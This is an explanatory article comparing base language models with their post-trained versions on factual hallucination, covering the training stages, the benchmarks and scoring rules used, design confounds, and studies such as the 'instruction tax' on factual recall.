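# The effect of post-training on hallucination, measured against the base model

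## How a base model and its post-trained version are compared

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for a given text, the probability of each token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers build one in two phases. Pretraining on trillions of tokens of web pages, code, books and papers produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, or into a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The chatbots most people use are post-trained models.

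Base and post-trained models both hallucinate, which here means that they state something false about the world as if it were true. Published results conflict on whether post-training makes this more or less common. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) reports that models recall fewer facts after being tuned to follow instructions. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that DeepSeek reported better factual accuracy for its reasoning model R1, while OpenAI reported more hallucination from its o3 model than from the earlier o1. Some of the conflict comes from differences between the models, but much of it comes from how researchers measure hallucination. They count different outcomes, start from different checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), and give the base and post-trained models their questions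 in different forms.

### The training stages

Pretraining has one objective, which is to raise the probability of the actual next token at each position in the text. The network learns facts as a by-product, because it can better predict the end of a sentence about the capital of Burkina Faso if it can produce "Ouagadougou". The objective has no term for truth, so a falsehood in the training text counts as much as a fact. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models with their data and code, split pretraining into three steps for its Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network trained first on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, a step developers call midtraining, and finally on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the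 length of text it can handle.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but uses different training text. Each example is a prompt followed by the kind of response the developers want, which the model learns to reproduce. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete public recipe, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and mixes existing public datasets with synthetic examples for particular skills. A response in such a dataset may contain a fact that the base model could not have produced, and SFT still trains the model to state it.

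Preference training uses judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then adjust the language model so that its responses earn a higher predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and uses a reference copy of the starting model to keep the weights from drifting too far. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues built many of their preference pairs from one response by the SFT model and one by another model. Each judgement applies to a whole response, so it does not show which sentence was false.

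In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers problems whose solutions a program can check, and it is rewarded only if its answer passes. Tülu 3 applied RLVR to mathematics and to instructions with precise, checkable requirements, and Olmo 3 extended it to code and general chat. Under the simplest version of this reward, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both receive nothing.

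Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *OLMoTrace* (2025) reports that OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an assistant from the generation before Olmo 3, was trained on 4,575 billion tokens in pretraining, 34 billion in midtraining, and 1.6 billion in SFT, DPO and RLVR combined. Post-training therefore accounts for about 0.03% of the total. That amount is unlikely to teach the model many new facts, but it is enough to change which facts the model gives when asked.

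### Errors about the world and errors about a document

People use "hallucination" for two different failures. *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (Hong, Gema and colleagues, 2024) separates factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with a text or instruction the user supplied. Naming Charles Lindbergh as the first person to walk on the moon is a factuality error. A summary that contradicts its source article is a faithfulness error, even if the summary is true.

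Post-training can push faithfulness and factuality in opposite directions. In Hong and colleagues' results, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B scored 4.6 points higher than its base model on faithfulness and 4.7 points lower on factuality. Averaging the two scores gives 47.0 for both models, which hides both changes. The comparisons here cover only factual errors in answers that a model gives from its weights, without a source document.

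### Correct, wrong and declined

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or decline to answer. Suppose researchers ask a base model and its post-trained version the same 100 questions. The base model answers all of them, 40 correctly and 60 wrongly. The post-trained version answers 36 correctly and 24 wrongly, and says it doesn't know the answer to the other 40.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
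| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 40 | 36 |
| Wrong | 60 | 24 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy (correct ÷ all questions) | 40% | 36% |
| Error rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 60% | 24% |
| Attempted accuracy (correct ÷ questions answered) | 40% | 60% |

Post-training reduced both accuracy and hallucination in this pair. A reader who wants as many correct facts as possible will prefer the base model for its higher accuracy, while one more concerned about false statements will prefer the tuned model, because post-training cut the error rate by more than half. The tuned model also has much higher attempted accuracy, which measures how often an answer is correct when the model gives one.

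These percentages don't show whether the tuned model has lost any facts. The counts fit a model that has the same knowledge as its base but withholds 40 answers, four of which would have been right, and they fit equally well a model that lost ten facts and gained six. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to make the model answer every question or sample from it repeatedly. Khalil and Mourad do the latter. They draw 8 to 12 answers per question and record how often the most frequent answer is correct and how often the correct answer appears at all, which they call the ceiling. A fact that appears in only one of twelve samples is still in the weights. The ceiling has a weakness when used to compare base and tuned models, because a model whose answers vary less produces fewer distinct answers in the same number of samples. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu,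 Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes earlier studies that associate preference training with less varied output.

Researchers who want a single number have to decide what a declined question is worth. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced a test called SimpleQA at OpenAI and combined accuracy with attempted accuracy by taking their harmonic mean, the F-score. With C correct answers, N questions and A attempts, this works out as

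F = 2C / (N + A)

which gives 40% for the invented base model and 45% for the tuned one. The formula still rewards guessing. One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is right with probability q, adds 2q on average to the numerator, so it raises the score whenever q is more than half the current F. The tuned model in the example would gain by guessing on any question where its chance of being right exceeds 22.5%.

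Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score has this kind of loophole and suggest a score without it, which gives one point for a correct answer, zero for a declined question, and minus p points for a wrong answer. The evaluator chooses p. In the example, the two models tie at p = 1/9, and any larger penalty puts the tuned model ahead. At p = 9, a model needs more than 90% attempted accuracy to score above zero, and none of the models Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 did.

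Two real models differ in the same way as the invented pair. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% wrongly, and declined almost none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% wrongly, and declined 35.0%. A table that listed only correct answers would make GPT-4o look more factual, even though it also gave far more wrong answers. The two are unrelated commercial models, so this comparison does not measure the effect of post-training.

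All these measures count a wrong answer as wrong, even if the model phrases it tentatively. Calibration, or how well a model's confidence tracks its correctness, requires separate measures.

### The tests, and what they do with refusals

Most of the evidence comes from four sets of short-answer questions. The oldest is TriviaQA, which has about 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts and collected from 14 quiz websites. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built it to test reading comprehension and attached about six documents to each question. Later researchers removed the documents to make a "closed-book" test of what the model can produce from its weights.

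*Natural Questions* (Redfield, Epstein and colleagues, 2019) is built from real, anonymised queries to Google's search engine. For each query, annotators looked at a Wikipedia page from the top search results and marked the answer if there was one. The closed-book version that most papers use, NQ-open, has 3,610 test questions.

Both sets lean towards well-known subjects, whereas PopQA, introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), focuses on obscure ones. A script generated its 14,000 questions by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, a public database. The templates cover 16 kinds of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. Scoring is lenient, because an answer counts as correct if any part of it exactly matches an accepted answer.

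In their standard form, none of these three tests has a separate category for declining to answer. A refusal does not match the reference answer, so it counts as a failure, just as a false answer does. On any of these tests, the tuned model in the invented example would score four points lower than its base, and the score would not show that it makes 36 fewer false statements.

SimpleQA contains 4,326 narrow questions, such as whom the linguist Bernard Comrie married in 1985. Each has a single answer on which two people agreed independently, though Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the reference answers are faulty. The set includes only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models got wrong. A language model grades the tested model's answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

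The definitions of these three grades also vary between papers. Under Wei and colleagues' 2024 definitions, an answer that gives only part of what the question asks, without contradicting the rest, counts as not attempted. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's weights, uses a SimpleQA grading prompt that lists "incomplete" answers under incorrect. If a question asks for the day, month and year an album went gold and a model gives only the year, its answer is graded not attempted under the 2024 definitions but incorrect under the 2026 prompt. This choice affects both attempted accuracy and error rate, and two papers that report "SimpleQA" may have made it differently.

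The tests also differ in how large a change they can show. Wei and colleagues call TriviaQA and Natural Questions too easy for current models, and *HalluLens* (2025), a later hallucination benchmark, describes them as saturated. This is true for the largest commercial systems but not for the smaller open models that have a published base version. In Yao and colleagues' tests, base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters got between 45% and 68% of TriviaQA right, and between 5% and 10% of SimpleQA. A model that starts at 5% has almost no accuracy to lose, so TriviaQA is the better test of whether these models have lost facts. SimpleQA mostly shows what a model does with questions it cannot answer.

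Long answers need another method, since a single biography can contain dozens of true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, break each response into short claims that carry one piece of information apiece and check every claim against Wikipedia. For a response y,

f(y) = (claims in y that the source supports) / (all claims in y)

and a model's score is the average of f(y) over the prompts it responded to. This supported-claim share rests on assumptions that *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source reimplementation, restates: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim weighs the same, and the source does not contradict itself. A claim that is true but missing from Wikipedia counts as unsupported.

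FActScore excludes refusals and scores a model only on the prompts it responded to, which matters a good deal when comparing base and tuned models. In Min and colleagues' human evaluation, ChatGPT responded to 85.8% of biography requests and scored 58.3%, while InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, responded to 99.5% and scored 42.5%. If each refusal counted as a response with no supported claims, the scores would be 50.0% and 42.3%, and the gap would shrink from about 16 points to about 8. Min and colleagues note that the score measures precision but not recall, so a model can raise it by refusing often or claiming little.

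### Three ways to set up the comparison

The simplest design is to give the same questions to a base model and to the assistant its developer made from it. This measures the total effect of everything the developer did after pretraining, on a model that people use, but it cannot attribute that effect to any one stage. It also tests only one post-training recipe. Tülu 3 and Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct start from the same base models. In Lambert and colleagues' evaluation on PopQA, Tülu 3 scored 29.1% and Llama 3.1 Instruct 20.2% at 8 billion parameters, while at 70 billion they scored 46.5% and 46.4%. A researcher who compared the small base model with only one of these assistants could reach different conclusions about post-training depending on the assistant chosen.

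Many post-trained models also have no public base version. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba's widely used open model Qwen 3 32B has none, and Khalil and Mourad could form base and post-trained pairs for only four of the eight models they probed. The companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish their base versions, so outsiders cannot run this comparison on the models with the most users.

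A finer comparison uses checkpoints saved after each stage of post-training. Lambert and colleagues released the Tülu 3 models after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, at three sizes, so anyone can follow one model through its training. At 405 billion parameters, the PopQA accuracies were 55.7%, 55.4% and 55.5%. Differences that small could be sampling noise, and the two later stages had almost no effect on this measure. The results table has no row for the base model, so it doesn't show what effect SFT had. Even in a more complete table, each stage would start from the model the previous stage produced, so comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints would measure the effect of DPO only when it follows SFT and uses that run's data. The effect might differ with another order or other data.

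Controlled training removes some of this uncertainty because researchers do the post-training themselves, starting several runs from one checkpoint and varying a single factor. Two recent papers illustrate the set-up, though they study the detection of training data rather than hallucination. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a treated model and a control that went through SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR with identical settings, so any difference at the end must come from the treatment or from chance. *WildTrace* (2026) reports separate SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning runs, each starting from the released Olmo 3 checkpoint that normally precedes that stage. Ettinger and colleagues also trained versions of Olmo 3 by reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without SFT, so the effect of reinforcement learning can be studied by itself.

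A controlled experiment on hallucination might vary the share of SFT examples whose facts the base model cannot produce. A matched pair cannot isolate the effect of that share, because the developer chose the data once and changed many things together. However, academic runs are less realistic because they use small models, short training and narrow datasets. An effect that is clear under those conditions may be faint or absent in a commercial recipe that mixes millions of examples.

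### What else differs between the two models

Even a clean pair differs in ways unrelated to knowledge, most obviously in how the questions are presented. A base model has not been trained specifically to answer questions, so researchers usually give it a few worked examples and an unfinished one to complete. Khalil and Mourad's prompt for lake areas, for example, gives the areas of some other lakes in full sentences and ends with "The total area of Vygozero is". The tuned model usually gets its question inside a chat template, the fixed markup used in post-training to separate the user's turns from the model's. Comparing the two models' answers to these different prompts changes both the weights and the prompt at once.

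The remedy is a two-by-two design that varies them separately.

| | Completion prompt with examples | Chat template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base weights | A | D |
| Tuned weights | B | C |

The usual comparison is between a base model given a plain prompt and its post-trained version given a prompt in its chat template, so both the weights and the prompt change. Testing the post-trained model on the plain prompt as well separates the two effects. Experimenters often don't test the base model with a chat template, because it has none of its own. Khalil and Mourad tested the other three combinations for their four model pairs, and for Google's Gemma 3 models they found that most of the loss came from the change in weights.

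In other cases, the chat template lowers performance. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports an experiment in which an edit to the internal activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, was supposed to make it pick out one particular fact from a list. The edit worked in 72.2% of cases with a plain prompt and in 48.0% inside the chat template, using the same weights. The facts were in the prompt, so the experiment shows how much the format can matter but doesn't measure recall from memory.

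*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) reports that adding worked examples in the same wording as the question can nearly double measured recall, so comparing a base model with examples to a tuned model without them favors the base model. To avoid this, Yao and colleagues give base models three examples and put the same three inside the user's message for chat models. Examples also affect refusals. If every example ends in an answer, the prompt gives the base model a pattern of always answering, which may explain the zero in the "declined" row of the invented table. For questions that can lack an answer, Khalil and Mourad marked about a third of their examples as "none", and their base model then declined many such questions.

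In their probe, Khalil and Mourad tried several phrasings on each model and reported the result from the best one, which they chose using the same 100 questions they scored. They concede that this inflates the figures, especially for models whose results vary a lot between phrasings.

Extracting the answer from a model's output is another source of error, and it can be larger than any effect of training. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, gave InstructGPT 301 questions from NQ-open, once with 64 worked examples and once with none. Under exact matching, which accepts only the listed answer strings, accuracy was 33.9% with examples and 12.6% without. Human judges marked 75.8% and 71.4% of the same answers correct. Most of the gap under exact matching arose because the model replied in full sentences when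 it had no examples, and these don't match a two-word reference answer. A post-trained model that has learned to reply in sentences will score too low under exact matching for the same reason.

Automatic graders that judge meaning avoid this but can make the opposite error. When Kamalloo and colleagues used InstructGPT itself as the grader, it scored the long answers at 77.1% and the short ones at 67.8%, reversing the human ranking. Of the 86 long answers that human judges had marked wrong, 47 contained statements that the judges could not trace to any evidence. InstructGPT accepted 30 of those 47, and GPT-4 accepted 9. Later graders may well do better, but a grader that too readily accepts fluent detail will favour whichever model writes more of it, usually the tuned one.

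Length also distorts the claim-by-claim scores. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were less often correct than claims near the start in all three systems they studied, probably because the well-known facts come first and early errors lead to later ones. If post-training teaches a model to write twice as much, its share of supported claims will therefore tend to fall even if its knowledge is unchanged. On short-answer tests, the effect of length depends on the scoring rule. PopQA's matching accepts a reply that lists two candidate answers if either is right, whereas SimpleQA marks it incorrect because one contradicts the reference. Qiu and colleagues traced two post-training pipelines stage by stage and found that each model acquired its own conventions of structure, wording and formatting during SFT, and that preference training then altered some of them. Style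 therefore changes during the same stages whose effect on factual accuracy is being measured.

A subtler problem is that the base model may already have been trained on instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the midtraining of Olmo 3 to prepare it for post-training, and still call the result a base model, as most developers would. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) credits a specialised data mix, used late in the previous generation's pretraining, with large gains on many benchmarks. Midtraining for the 32-billion-parameter model of that generation used about twenty times as much text as its post-training. If a base model has already been trained on instructions and answers, comparing it with its post-trained version will understate the effect of such data. The Allen Institute also releases checkpoints from before midtraining, but a comparison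 using one of those would also include the effect of tens of billions of tokens of new factual text.

Papers on reasoning models tend to use "base" or "backbone" for whatever checkpoint the reasoning training started from, which may already be an assistant. Yao and colleagues say they compare each reasoning model with the closest non-reasoning version they could obtain. For three of the four models that had both SFT and reinforcement learning, this was an instruction-tuned model. But one of their tables lists Llama 3.3 70B as "Base", although Meta released that model only in instruction-tuned form. Such a comparison measures what reasoning training adds to an existing assistant. It leaves out any facts the model lost, or refusals it learned, when it was first trained to be an assistant.

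## Whether released post-trained models recall fewer facts

Since at least 2023, researchers have compared base models with the assistants made from them. Some found that the assistants scored lower, and others found that they scored higher. The early studies mostly reported averages over several kinds of test, only some of which required the model to produce a fact from its weights. A 2026 study measured recall more directly and found large losses in some models and almost none in others.

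### Early comparisons

*Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023) tested models on medicine and concluded that instruction tuning and RLHF make hallucination harder to control. Its reasoning tests use multiple-choice questions from medical exams in four countries. In one test, the model judges whether a randomly suggested option is correct. In another, "none of the above" replaces the right option. A third contains nonsense questions that the model should recognise as fake. Llama 2 70B averaged 72.3% accuracy across the three tests, and its chat version averaged 11.3%. Accuracy also fell steeply for the smaller Llama 2 models, but only from 59.1% to 52.1% for Falcon 40B.

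These tests measure judgement about medical questions more than recall, and formatting accounts for part of the drop in accuracy. The models had to reply in JSON, a structured data format, and Pal and colleagues counted any reply their software could not read as a failure. The software could not read 41.1% of the 70B chat model's replies on the suggested-answer test and 24.9% on the "none of the above" test. But it could read all the model's replies to the nonsense questions, and accuracy on those was still only 5.5%, against 97.3% for the base model. The chat model apparently treated most of the nonsense questions as real.

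Med-HALT also has four memory tests, in which the model must supply the title or link of a paper in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. All three Llama 2 chat models beat their bases on these tests, with the 70B model rising from 8.0% to 13.1% on average. These gains don't show better recall, because a stock reply could also explain them. The reply format includes a yes-or-no field for whether the paper exists, and the top score on three of the four tests is exactly 40.46%, which Falcon and MPT models reached seven times between them. Different models are unlikely to recall exactly the same number of papers on different tests, but they would get the same score by giving a stock reply that the scoring accepted for 40.46% of the items. The Llama chat models may have given that reply more often than their bases did.

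The Hallucinations Leaderboard, where Mistral-7B gained faithfulness and lost factuality after tuning, covers seven tuned models. Factuality scores rose for four and fell for three. Hong and colleagues describe the changes as slight, with one exception, but they differed considerably even among developers who started from identical weights. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B gained 2.4 points, while Vicuna, made from the same base, gained 11.3. Three assistants made from Mistral-7B changed by −4.7, −0.3 and +2.0 points. The factuality score combines recall tests such as TriviaQA and PopQA with tasks that only require judging whether a given statement is true.

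Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2024), in *Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?*, ran the leaderboard's tests on more models to see whether hallucination differs between Transformers and recurrent models. Their models included 17 pairs of base and tuned versions. On closed-book question answering, eight of the tuned models scored higher than their bases and nine scored lower, with changes from −6.9 points (Gemma 2B) to +5.2 (Mistral-7B). Both first-generation Gemma models and all three Llama 2 models scored lower than their bases after tuning, while all the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models scored higher.

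Even the eight gains may not reflect better recall, because a category average can rise while the model recalls fewer facts. Huang and colleagues' closed-book category averages scores on TriviaQA, NQ-open and PopQA with scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions and is multiple-choice on this leaderboard. They report that tuning helped every model on TruthfulQA and none on TriviaQA.

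The two papers also report different scores for the same models. The base version of Llama 2 7B has a factuality score of 40.1 in Hong and colleagues' table and 42.5 in Huang and colleagues'. That gap is as large as the gain Hong and colleagues attribute to chat tuning, and in the later paper chat tuning changes the score by only −0.1. Differences of two or three points on this leaderboard are therefore weak evidence about the effect of post-training.

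Huang and colleagues suggest that the losses occur because fine-tuning overwrites part of what pretraining stored. They did not test this directly, and one of their experiments gives it little support. They took Llama 3 8B, reset or replaced a quarter or a half of its attention layers (the parts that pass information between tokens), retrained those layers, and then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning. Closed-book scores changed by between −0.42 and +0.14 points. Routine, large-scale overwriting of facts would probably have caused a bigger drop, although this average also includes TruthfulQA, which could hide some of it.

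### The instruction tax

Khalil and Mourad came to the question through a competition to fill gaps in a database of facts. Entrants had to use a model with at most 32 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it or letting it look anything up. Given a subject and a relation, such as a person and "city of death", the system had to list every correct answer, or return nothing if there was none.

To choose a model, they first tested the models on 100 questions about the surface areas of places such as lakes. An answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference value. For each of the four pairs, the table gives the accuracy of the most frequent answer, which measures factual recall, and the ceiling over the 8 to 12 samples. The last column comes from the full competition system.

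| Model | Base, completion prompt | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion prompt | Ceiling, base → tuned | Full-system loss from tuned weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.880 | 0.590 | 0.580 | 0.95 → 0.69 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.720 | 0.370 | 0.320 | 0.84 → 0.47 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.710 | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.016 |

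The tuned version of Gemma 3 27B gave the right area for 29 fewer questions out of 100 than its base model. Giving the tuned model the base model's completion prompt did not help, so the chat format cannot be the reason for the loss. Khalil and Mourad call this loss an "instruction tax". The loss was even larger in Gemma 3 12B.

For the other two pairs the loss was 0.08, which is weak evidence with only 100 questions. If we treat the two models' answers as independent, that gap is about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. The Gemma 3 gaps are about five standard errors, far too large to be explained by chance or by how Khalil and Mourad picked each model's best phrasing. They also tested the models on the seating capacities of venues, and no tuned model beat its base in any of the eight comparisons (four pairs, two relations).

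The full competition had 475 test questions across six relations. For each question, the score is

F₁ = 2T / (|S| + |G|)

where S is the set of answers the system gave, G is the correct set, and T is the number of matches. Returning nothing earns 1 when there is no correct answer and 0 otherwise. With the base version of Gemma 3 27B the average was 0.684, and with the tuned version 0.568.

The gap of 0.116 does not isolate the effect of tuning, because the two models ran in different systems. The base model continued a list of examples 64 to 256 times per question, and its system kept the answers that recurred often enough. For questions about where people died, the system first checked whether the person was dead. The tuned model received instructions that suggested different ways to approach the question, then judged each candidate answer yes or no. A small statistical model combined these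 signals.

Khalil and Mourad therefore ran the completion system on both models in each of the four pairs, changing only the weights, apart from refitting the thresholds for each model. The tuned weights lowered the score by 0.085 for both Gemma 3 models and by 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo, and did not lower it for Gemma 2 27B. For Gemma 3 27B, the weights account for roughly three quarters of the headline gap.

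Running tuned models in the completion system, which was built around a base model, doesn't explain much of the loss. The tuned Gemma 2 lost nothing in that system. And if the tuned weights lowered the score by 0.085, the tuned Gemma 3 27B must have scored about 0.599 there, which is higher than the 0.568 it scored in the system designed for tuned models.

The size of the gap varied considerably with the kind of fact. The base system scored 0.820 on areas and the tuned system scored 0.617. On seating capacities they scored 0.316 and 0.160, and on the countries that border a given country, 0.958 and 0.946. The two systems differ in more than their weights, so part of each gap is not due to the weights. Still, the pattern suggests that tuning mostly affected access to exact, rarely mentioned numbers and had little effect on well-known facts.

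The competition score doesn't show which model makes more false statements. Nearly a fifth of the questions have no correct answer, so models earn points for returning nothing on those as well as for recalling facts. A tuned model could lose points by stating falsehoods or by returning nothing too often. Khalil and Mourad break the score down into precision and recall only for their final base-model system.

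### Erased or suppressed

Khalil and Mourad infer from the fall in the ceiling for Gemma 3 27B that "the tuned model forgot facts it learned". This is a stronger claim than that the model recalls fewer facts, because it means the facts are no longer in the weights.

The paper describes this comparison inconsistently. In the text, 0.69 is the tuned model's ceiling with the completion prompt, but according to the caption of the results table, the ceilings compare the base model with the chat version. If the caption is right, both the prompt and the weights changed between the two figures.

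The larger problem is the number of samples. If a model gives the right answer with probability p each time, the chance of seeing it at least once in n samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.05 and n = 12 this is 46%, so more than half of the facts that the model produces once in twenty attempts would look forgotten. With n = 8, two thirds would.

A tuned model is especially likely to fail this test, because post-training tends to concentrate probability on the leading answer. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured this on multiple-choice questions in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Post-training multiplied the gap in log-probability between a model's first and second choices by about two to twenty. Their models did not include Gemma 3, and the effect may differ when a model writes out a number.

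For example, suppose a base model gives one wrong area with probability 0.6, the right one with probability 0.2, and another wrong one with probability 0.2. The right answer then has a 93% chance of appearing at least once in 12 samples. If tuning triples every gap in log-probability, the right answer's probability drops to about 0.034 and its chance of appearing in 12 samples falls to 34%, even though the model still ranks the answers in the same order.

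Khalil and Mourad observed something similar in a base model. When they sampled at a very low temperature, which favours the most likely tokens, the 64 answers to a question became nearly identical. The weights had not changed, so a low ceiling can come from how probability is spread, without any loss of knowledge.

Reduced variety cannot be the whole explanation. In the example, tuning leaves the most frequent answer unchanged, so accuracy by majority vote would not change. In the Gemma 3 models, majority-vote accuracy fell by 0.29 and 0.35, so tuning must have moved a wrong answer ahead of the right one for many questions. That makes the model worse for users, but a dozen samples can't show whether the right answer is now in second place or gone.

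Elsewhere in the paper, Khalil and Mourad say more carefully that facts the base model can recover become extremely rare in the tuned model's output, and their data support that claim. Showing that the facts were erased would require measuring the probability each model assigns to the correct number, or testing whether a little further training on unrelated facts brings the lost answers back, which would mean the facts had been suppressed instead.

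### Tests on which tuned models keep up

Two other studies found that tuned models did at least as well as their bases, and one of them included Gemma 3 27B. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested what models know about the population of the United States. A typical item concerns the share of people of a certain age and sex who have diabetes. The model sees a question with lettered answers, and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the letters with survey data. If D is the distance between the model's distribution and the real one, and D₀ is the distance for an uninformed guess, the score is

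100 × max(1 − D/D₀, 0)

Plečko and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of five models on 94 such tasks. In every pair the tuned version was equal or better overall, though Gemma 3 and DeepSeek did worse on some individual tasks after tuning.

This does not contradict the instruction tax. The benchmark measures estimates of proportions, and a model can use general knowledge to make a fair guess at how many sixty-year-olds have diabetes without having memorised the figure, but it can't work out the area of a Russian lake that way. All the models also did badly, so tuning had little room to lower the base models' scores. With the letter probabilities read as population shares, the best of the tuned models averaged 17 out of 100 on these tasks. Much of the improvement came from tasks on which the base model scored zero and the tuned one did not, which could reflect better knowledge or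 only better handling of the question format.

The sycophancy study is more detailed. Yao and colleagues recorded the accuracy of 13 checkpoints before applying any pressure, and the table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions each one answered correctly. MMLU covers 57 school and professional subjects, ARC-Challenge covers science, and the last column shows results on a question set from earlier sycophancy research.

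| Checkpoint | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 56 | 68 | 38 | 63 |
| OLMo 2 7B, after SFT | 56 | 77 | 45 | 69 |
| OLMo 2 7B, after DPO | 58 | 77 | 47 | 69 |
| OLMo 2 7B, final | 57 | 76 | 45 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 64 | 77 | 41 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67 | 83 | 58 | 76 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 63 | 78 | 50 | 73 |
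| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 63 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 64 | 78 | 48 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 71 | 89 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 71 | 89 | 68 | 77 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 58 | 73 | 39 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 58 | 78 | 54 | 76 |

No final model scored below its base on any of the four sets. Scores on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, hardly changed. With a sample of 1,140 MMLU questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so even Llama's three-point gain may be partly noise. TruthfulQA scores rose most, by 6 to 17 points. They also rose for every model in Huang and colleagues' study. In the two families with checkpoints between stages, nearly all of the change happened by the end of SFT, and DPO and the final stage raised or lowered scores by a point or two.

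### Why the results differ

Multiple-choice tests only require the model to rank the right answer above three alternatives. It may do this easily even for a fact it now produces in 3% of free attempts, particularly if the wrong number it prefers is not among the options. Flat MMLU scores are therefore compatible with a considerable loss of free recall. They are still evidence that the models tested did not lose facts on a large scale, because a model that had lost them would also be worse at recognising them. But none of those models was a Gemma 3, and exam questions concern much better-known facts than the areas of minor lakes.

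The choice of prompt can also favour either the base or the tuned model. Yao and colleagues gave base models a plain prompt and tuned models a chat template, with no worked examples in either. SFT trains a model to follow instructions such as "answer with a single letter only", so it can raise a multiple-choice score without adding knowledge. OLMo 2 gained nine points on ARC-Challenge in the same stage that left its MMLU score at 56%, which looks more like better instruction-following than newly learned science. Khalil and Mourad gave their base models examples to copy, so those models did not need to understand an instruction. Their comparison using the same completion prompt for base and tuned models is the better test of how tuning affected recall.

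The remaining possible explanation is the tuning recipe. Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B are both Google models of about the same size, yet Khalil and Mourad measured a loss of 0.08 on the area questions for one and 0.29 for the other. The base models also differ, so this pair alone can't show which part of Google's recipe was responsible. The later stages don't have to lower recall, since some reinforcement learning can raise it.

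Llama 3.1 8B allows a cleaner comparison because Meta's Instruct model and Tülu 3 start from the same base weights. Llama 3.1 Instruct beat the final Tülu 3 by between 3 and 10 points on all four of Yao and colleagues' multiple-choice sets. But it trailed Tülu 3 by about nine points in Lambert and colleagues' evaluation on PopQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself. Neither result shows how far either model moved from the base on free recall. Still, the two kinds of test ranked the models in opposite orders, so a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to whether an assistant has kept its base model's recall.

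## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Post-training recipes differ in how much they reduce recall, but comparing released models does not isolate the ingredient responsible. One possible cause is SFT examples that state facts the model never learned in pretraining. Training on these examples may teach the model to assert answers without knowledge to support them, even on questions outside the training data.

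### Where the conjecture came from

An early version of the argument concerns imitation in general. Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, considered a model that learns to reproduce what human experts did, as happens in SFT, when the expert knows something the model doesn't. Write h for the information the model lacks and x for the expert's words. The model can't see h, so the best it can do is match

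P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

where P(h) is the model's own estimate of how likely each h is. Drawing x from this distribution amounts to picking an h at random according to those estimates and then writing as though it were true. Suppose an expert writes that a minor poet was born in Leeds, while the model gives Leeds a 10% chance and London 30%. A perfect imitator will name London three times as often as Leeds, in the same assured tone as the expert. It will hardly ever say that it doesn't know, because the expert did know and never said so. Gao adds that the mismatch can run the other way, since a model that knows more than its demonstrator learns to act as if it knew less.

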